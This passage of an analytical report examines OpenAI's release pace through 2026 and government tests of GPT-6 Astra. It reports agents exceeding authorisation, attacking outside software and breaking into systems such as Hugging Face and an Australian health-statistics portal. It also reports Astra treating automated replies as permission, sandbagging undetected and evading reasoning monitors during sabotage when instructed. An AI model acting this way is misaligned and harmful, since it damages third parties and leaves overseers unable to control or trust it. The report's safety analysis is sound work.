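The percentages measure different things, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The AISI figure counts completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. Sol may have been just as willing at times but less able to finish. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which skill alone probably doesn't explain.

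Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* mentions another difference, which is that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed an attack. An agent that believes the permitted methods have failed has more reason to look for others. Many of the agents in July were in a similar position.

AISI thinks the main limitation of the simulation is that a model may notice it isn't real. Astra could have attacked more freely because it realised that no one would get hurt, or held back because it suspected a test. OpenAI's honeypots have the same weakness, and the revised system card lists evaluation awareness as one reason for caution.

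Astra's training seems to have partly worked, teaching it to ask for authorisation but not what counts as authorisation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. When an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The two tests support a narrower claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI built a test for a known failure and released a successor that passed it, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. But when AISI changed the target and the method, a related failure appeared more often in the new model than in the old one. AISI concluded that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing a model, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown. It called this an urgent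 and open problem.

### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch any failures that training doesn't prevent. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that this method was less dependable than with Sol.

Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this under instruction, and has found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check alignment that don't depend on written reasoning.

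Lessons about safeguards can therefore go out of date. OpenAI learned from its experience with Sol to monitor more widely, but it couldn't learn from that experience how well the same monitors would work on a model better at controlling what they read.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1

On the day AISI published its test, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done.

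Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from being lazy, which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Customers want persistence from an agent that works alone for hours, but persistence also kept OpenAI's agents going in July when they should have stopped. A developer can't simply remove this fault, because each correction may make the product less useful.

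With this decision, OpenAI kept the promise it had made after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, which was to let behaviour problems block a release. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 in its own tests and acted on it before customers had the model, so no one had to protest and there was nothing to roll back.

OpenAI spoke of an "extremely high bar" but published no score that GPT-6.1 had missed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was worse than the GPT-6 Astra already on sale. While holding back the newer model, OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra available and expanded its use. On 29 September it added a section to the system card about dots, "always-on agents built to handle everything", which run on GPT-6 Astra.

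In September, OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The same month, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

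GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber capability and High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop further AI. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, the public went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, which was a larger step. Under OpenAI's own theory of small steps, that is a drawback, though probably a minor one here.

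### From learning after release to proof before it

The pauses came as the leading companies changed their stated views. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He also wanted outsiders to evaluate the companies' models, and Altman endorsed the idea. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers on 22 November to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

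On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this a company proposal that required proof of sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that without common standards it could not know whether other laboratories were taking similar care.

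OpenAI favours defining the thresholds by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

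Perplexity has the advantage of changing fairly smoothly as models grow, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Pachocki acknowledged, according to TechCrunch, that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' past scores, but it computed them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. GPT-4 had shown that a company can forecast this kind of score accurately and still be surprised by a particular skill. If a model's hacking ability jumped while its perplexity barely changed, the model would stay below the threshold.

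OpenAI proposed that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether developers can monitor the model. Its own models were getting worse by that criterion at the time, since it had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI did not say what level of monitorability would be too low, or who would enforce the rule.

OpenAI continued to practice iterative deployment. It released Astra to paying customers within a month of warning that the model might be Critical, and it released another version after withholding one. It also added a rule for when to stop, part of which had been in writing since April 2025. Mowshowitz had said the strategy needed such a rule to work, and Altman's 2023 plan had promised one only in general terms.

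The burden of proof has changed more than the practice has. Under the November proposal, a developer would have to produce evidence of safety before proceeding, the reverse of what Brundage feared in 2025. Whether this changes much depends on who judges the evidence. Under OpenAI's existing framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

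Anthropic went further on the same day and asked for a law. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. He said that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The rule would guarantee people some time to study each model, but it would not limit how much more capable each one could be than the last.

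Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Like Altman, he was not proposing to stop AI development, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him describing a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The case against slowing down

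Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips behind advanced AI, called talk of extinction "doomsday narratives". President Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the economic benefits of the boom. In these remarks, neither man addressed the narrower worry behind the pauses, which was about agents that had already broken into other organisations' systems.

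David Sacks, an investor who used to advise Trump on AI, accepted that some caution was sensible but thought the companies should manage the risks themselves. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 gives his view some support, because no law required it. The events at Hugging Face count against his view, because OpenAI was managing its own risks then too, and its staff let the tests continue after a warning.

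Others distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argued that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could halt it. He also expected rules for the largest laboratories to protect them, since only they can afford the lawyers. The concern about incumbents also applies to OpenAI's proposal, because common standards would keep a cautious company from losing ground but could also shield it from new competitors.

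The argument about rivals is harder to dismiss, because it holds even if the danger is real. A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its training. Critics of a national slowdown make the same argument about China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If every American laboratory waited six weeks and China did not, the delay would use up at least a ninth of that lead and perhaps a quarter.

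Amodei accepts much of this, so he asks for a slower pace rather than a stop, and wants the law to bind every American developer. A short delay is an acceptable risk if the lead is as long as he thinks and the time produces better safeguards. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, although it had been listed for only 11 days and the rise may have had other causes.

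## Did the pace of release leave time to learn?

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for more time between model generations. Whether their earlier releases left enough time depends on how long each lesson took to learn and how soon the next model arrived.

### The eight cases compared

GPT-4o has two rows because OpenAI found one of its faults within days and took well over a year to measure the other.

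| Case | Size of step | Who had access | Time to find the main fault | Time to correct it | Did the next model use the lesson? | What changed outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Over 10 times the parameters | Research partners, then anyone | Feared misuse never appeared on a large scale | Nothing to correct | Yes: OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself | A few other groups held back similar models |
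| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Over 100 times the parameters | Approved customers, then open sign-up | About 9 months (AI Dungeon) | Under a month, with a crude filter | Yes: customers' prompts trained InstructGPT | Very little |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | Small, then large | Anyone | Days for Bing's threats, but months after signs in India | Days | Partly: ChatGPT users' reports helped train GPT-4 | A summit, and EU rules after 32 months |
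| GPT-4o: flattery, 2025 | An update | All ChatGPT users | 2 days | About 2 days | Yes: OpenAI trained GPT-5 against it | No clear change |
| GPT-4o: users in crisis, 2024–25 | Small | All ChatGPT users | 17 months to a published estimate | Partial correction in the same month | Partly: the tests came after GPT-5 | Lawsuits |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Large, by OpenAI's account | Invited users, soon very many | Days | 3 days (copyright) to 16 (videos of King) | OpenAI closed the app | A law on intimate images, automatic labels, a Disney deal |
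| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | Large in hacking | About 50 organisations, then 200; Fable 5 for anyone | 3 days (Fable 5's bypass) | 19 days | Yes: Fable 5 had new classifiers | Many more flaws disclosed, few of them patched in open-source code |
| Long-running agents, 2026 | Not published | OpenAI's staff | About 8 weeks from the first signs | 12 weeks from the first signs | Partly: too late for July's tests, in time for Astra | An outside investigation |
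| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Large in hacking | Some organisations, then paying customers | Before release, in a government test | Not known | A related fault kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market | Proposals for shared thresholds and a waiting period |

The last column lists what accompanied or followed each release, and some of it would have happened anyway. The effect of a release is easiest to see with Mythos Preview. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts about 1,500 high- or critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's announcement.

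### Visible, diffuse and hidden faults

A visible fault is one that an ordinary user can recognise in a single answer or video, such as flattery or a cartoon character in Nazi uniform. Once many people had the product, they noticed such faults within days, and OpenAI could correct them almost as fast.

These short times make wide release look more informative than it was, because small groups had already noticed something wrong. Users in India had complained about Bing's chatbot months before its public launch, and OpenAI's testers had thought the flattering GPT-4o felt wrong. Both companies went ahead anyway, and wide release then put them under pressure to act.

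Some faults appear only across many conversations or over a long time, such as users becoming dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have measured this dependence without mass use, but that alone did not reveal it.

Some faults give users no sign. OpenAI's agents built their message board inside the company's own tests, and OpenAI pieced together what had happened from an alert, its records and Hugging Face's announcement. Astra's attacks on outside software took place in a simulation, and AISI found the problem by designing a test for it. No customer reported either problem, so a longer gap between public releases would probably not have revealed them, though more time for testing or better attention to earlier warnings might have.

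The developer usually learned first, because it had the records and could change the model. The Hugging Face attack was an exception, because the victim knew about it before OpenAI did. Outside researchers had to wait for access before they could start their work. AISI published its simulation of supply-chain attacks 25 days after Astra's release. It published its result on the hardened network 89 days after the release, when GPT-6.2 Astra had already been out for two weeks.

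Lawmakers took longer still. The American law on intimate images came 15 months after the Sora preview, and Europe's rules for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

### Smaller steps, faster progress

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's main releases.

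| Release | Date | Days since the previous one | Index score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | | | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | 902 | | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | 128.8 | +2.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 218 | 142.7 | +13.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | 147.1 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | +2.9 |
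| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | | |

(Epoch took these data on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, and the public index does not cover models from before 2023. The table leaves out previews, updates to GPT-4, the small and Pro versions, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which scored below o1.)

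The steps did become smaller. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's main releases came 31 weeks apart on average, and each added about 6 points. After GPT-5 they came every eight weeks, and each one up to Sol added less than 2 points. But OpenAI's yearly progress did not slow, with scores rising by about 10 points a year in the earlier period and about 12 in the later one.

Some of the later releases may be closer to updates than to new generations, but the gap also shrank between models that OpenAI gave a new whole number. GPT-4 came 1,006 days after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5. The difference between one release and the next is also hard to measure. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap, so the long trend is much more reliable than any one difference in the table.

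Epoch AI finds that the best score across the industry has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In a separate analysis, it estimates that progress sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. The date and size of the acceleration depend on the method, but both analyses find a large one.

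When progress is 6 points a year, people have almost nine weeks to get used to each point, and at 14 points they have less than four. More frequent releases do not change that, but they make it less likely that people learn a lesson from one model before the next comes out. By the simple formula for learning between releases, if lessons take 12 weeks on average, shortening the gap between releases from 31 weeks to eight cuts the share learned in time from 93 to 49 percent. If lessons take two years, the share falls from 26 to 7 percent.

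The lesson that took OpenAI longest to learn was about users in crisis. It published its estimates of them 17 months after launching GPT-4o, and by then its best model scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4o had. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### What the index leaves out

A model's average score over many benchmarks can rise modestly while one dangerous skill improves sharply. OpenAI reports that success on a test of operating a computer rose from 65.7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6 percent with Astra. Between the same two models, success on Irregular's easy hacking tasks more than quadrupled. Anyone who prepared for Astra on the basis of its general ability would have been ready for the gain in computer use but caught off guard by the gain in hacking.

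The index also doesn't measure price, although a cheaper model can spread a capability to many more people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside it, outscored GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. Both GPT-6.2 models came out only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In the terms Bernardi and colleagues use, capability advanced modestly over those weeks, while the obstacles to its diffusion fell sharply.

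### How long a model stays in front

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by o1.

Epoch counts any model with a higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. It says several of the leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, interprets the data as a sign of fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps from one leader to the next.

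Companies now have less time to learn from their best model before a competitor overtakes it. OpenAI could study GPT-4 for almost a year after its release without losing first place. Since then, the leading model has usually been overtaken within two months.

A developer that learns a lesson late may also be unable to apply it, because by then anyone may be able to download a comparable model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If OpenAI discovers a danger in one of its models six months after release, it can still withdraw the model from its own servers, but people may already be running a model of similar general ability on theirs. At its recent pace, OpenAI itself would release about two more models during the four-month lag.

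### The next model already exists

The time to learn from a release is shorter than the gap between release dates, because developers start work on a model long before its predecessor comes out. If the new model's main training has already ended by then, experience with the predecessor can affect only the new model's post-training and safeguards.

This happened with GPT-4, whose main training ended in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release.

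The overlap was even clearer with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch's table dates the full release of o1 to 17 December 2024 and the first publication of o3 to 20 December. OpenAI had offered a preview of o1 since September, so it had some experience to draw on. But it had only the four months before o3's release in April 2025 to apply to o3 what it learned from users of the full o1 model.

The evidence for Astra is less direct. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, ten weeks before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material in the training data, and training can continue after it, so the date doesn't prove that the main training had ended before Sol came out. But a model from Astra's family was already running in OpenAI's tests on 19 July, ten days after Sol's release.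 The attack on Hugging Face also came more than ten weeks after the cutoff, so its lessons most likely reached Astra through late training, tests and monitoring.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its executives said the company develops several iterations at the same time, according to Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, which is hardly enough time to gather users' experience with one model, change the training data and train the next one from scratch.

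Some lessons may therefore come too late for the next model or two. Astra came out 18 weeks after its knowledge cutoff. If every model came out 18 weeks after its last training data, and a new one came out every eight weeks, anything people learned on the day of one release would be too late for the training data of the next two models and could first affect the third. The wait could be longer in practice because several releases may share the same underlying model.

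How much this matters depends on the fault. Post-training was enough to make GPT-5 less flattering and to teach InstructGPT to follow instructions, but it may not be enough when a fault comes from pre-training. GPT-3 had learned toxic material from its training data, and OpenAI had to filter the data for later models to reduce it. OpenAI says that its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. The changes to the data were presumably based on experience with models older than Sol.

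A good test is the easiest way to carry a lesson from one model to the next, because a developer can run it on any later model, however it was trained. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds of testing, so a known attack gets attention even if the people who first dealt with it have moved on. But relying on tests leaves most of the work until after training ends, when the model is close to release.

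### From months of testing to days

OpenAI appears to have sharply cut the time testers get to evaluate new models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that they were getting days, sometimes less than a week. They had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a cut from months to days. One person testing OpenAI's models at the time called the change "reckless" and said the company should be becoming more cautious. Some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

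The families' lawsuits allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only one week in 2024. These accounts come from unnamed testers and from opponents in court. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because OpenAI spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it. But the release dates support the claim that testing time has shrunk. A company that releases a model every eight weeks can't test each one for six months after training unless it tests several at once.

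OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. But it did not test or document every release to the same standard. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the company's revised Preparedness Framework overall but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

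The system cards of 2026 describe far more testing than a few people could do in a week. For Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers, in addition to the older jailbreaks. It also simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks. One person spending ten minutes checking each task would need about four and a half working years.

OpenAI's other announcements give a rough idea of how long people had to think about the test results, which the number of tests doesn't show. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, that Astra might be Critical, and it began the release four weeks later. Four weeks is longer than the periods testers complained about in 2025 but much shorter than the time GPT-4 got, although OpenAI considered Astra far more dangerous.

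### Whether faster tests are enough

The best argument for shorter testing is that the length of testing is a poor measure of its quality. In 2023 experts typed many of their attacks by hand. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations overnight, and developers can start testing before training ends. If each model differs only slightly from the last, testers can also reuse most of their work and focus on what has changed.

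This argument is convincing for faults that somebody already knows how to measure. OpenAI could check GPT-5 for flattery quickly because it had learned from the GPT-4o update what to look for. Before that update, automated tests would have missed the problem, however many the company ran, if none of them measured it. The few testers who felt that something was wrong needed a manager who was willing to give them time to work out what it was.

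Tests of a nearly finished model can also miss important changes made before release. The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 had this weakness.

Automation also can't shorten every test. Half of Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardened network took up to about 43 hours. A developer can run a thousand such attempts at once, but must wait for them to finish before changing the model and testing it again. A week allows only three full rounds of 43 hours, even if changing the model takes no time. Proper tests will take longer as models take on longer tasks.

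Tests of this sort can't detect harms that build up in people over months, because a developer who can simulate a conversation with a lonely user still can't simulate a year of that user's life with much confidence.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition tends to shorten the last weeks before a release, because by then the model exists and the company can choose the date. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, Altman said he would bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. Adler, who had just announced his departure from OpenAI, saw a trap in which even a responsible laboratory has to hurry because others can cut corners to catch up.

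GPT-5.2 followed a similar course. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored over 3 points higher than GPT-5.1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within 23 days, after what Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* calls an urgent internal push. OpenAI's executives said they had been developing the model for many months and not specifically in response to Google. They also defended its safety, citing improvements in how it handled self-harm and emotional reliance.

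Both accounts can be true. OpenAI can't have built a new model from nothing in 23 days, but Google could have caused it to finish one sooner. If so, the time saved came from the stage when a developer applies what it learned from the previous release.

As the pace of releases rose, so did expectations of speed. On the day of Astra's release, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Astra had come out eight weeks after Sol, exactly the average gap between OpenAI's releases since GPT-5.

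The next models may arrive even faster. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated High for speeding up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If such models speed up research but not the work of courts and legislatures, the gap between what the developer has learned and what society has learned will widen.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

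The companies' safety rules now also take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Goldman and Kahn read this as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

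Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises was firm. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework and clarifying its risk categories.

The case for the clause is reasonable. Once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents little harm, and its customers may move to a product with weaker safeguards. But like OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 in 2019, the clause can let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

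In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Epoch's figures suggest that this condition would seldom be met. Few would call seven weeks a significant lead, and no model since GPT-4 has held first place for 100 days. Anthropic could be further ahead with models it has not released, but outsiders would have to rely on its own account of that. A company following such a rule is least likely to pause when the race is close, which is when everyone has the strongest reason to hurry.

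Neither clause has prevented voluntary caution. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic later put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although rivals were still releasing theirs. Despite competition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also all reserve their strongest cyber tools for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This lets them sell new general models at the usual pace while the most dangerous functions spread more slowly, at least until an open-weight model offers them to everyone.
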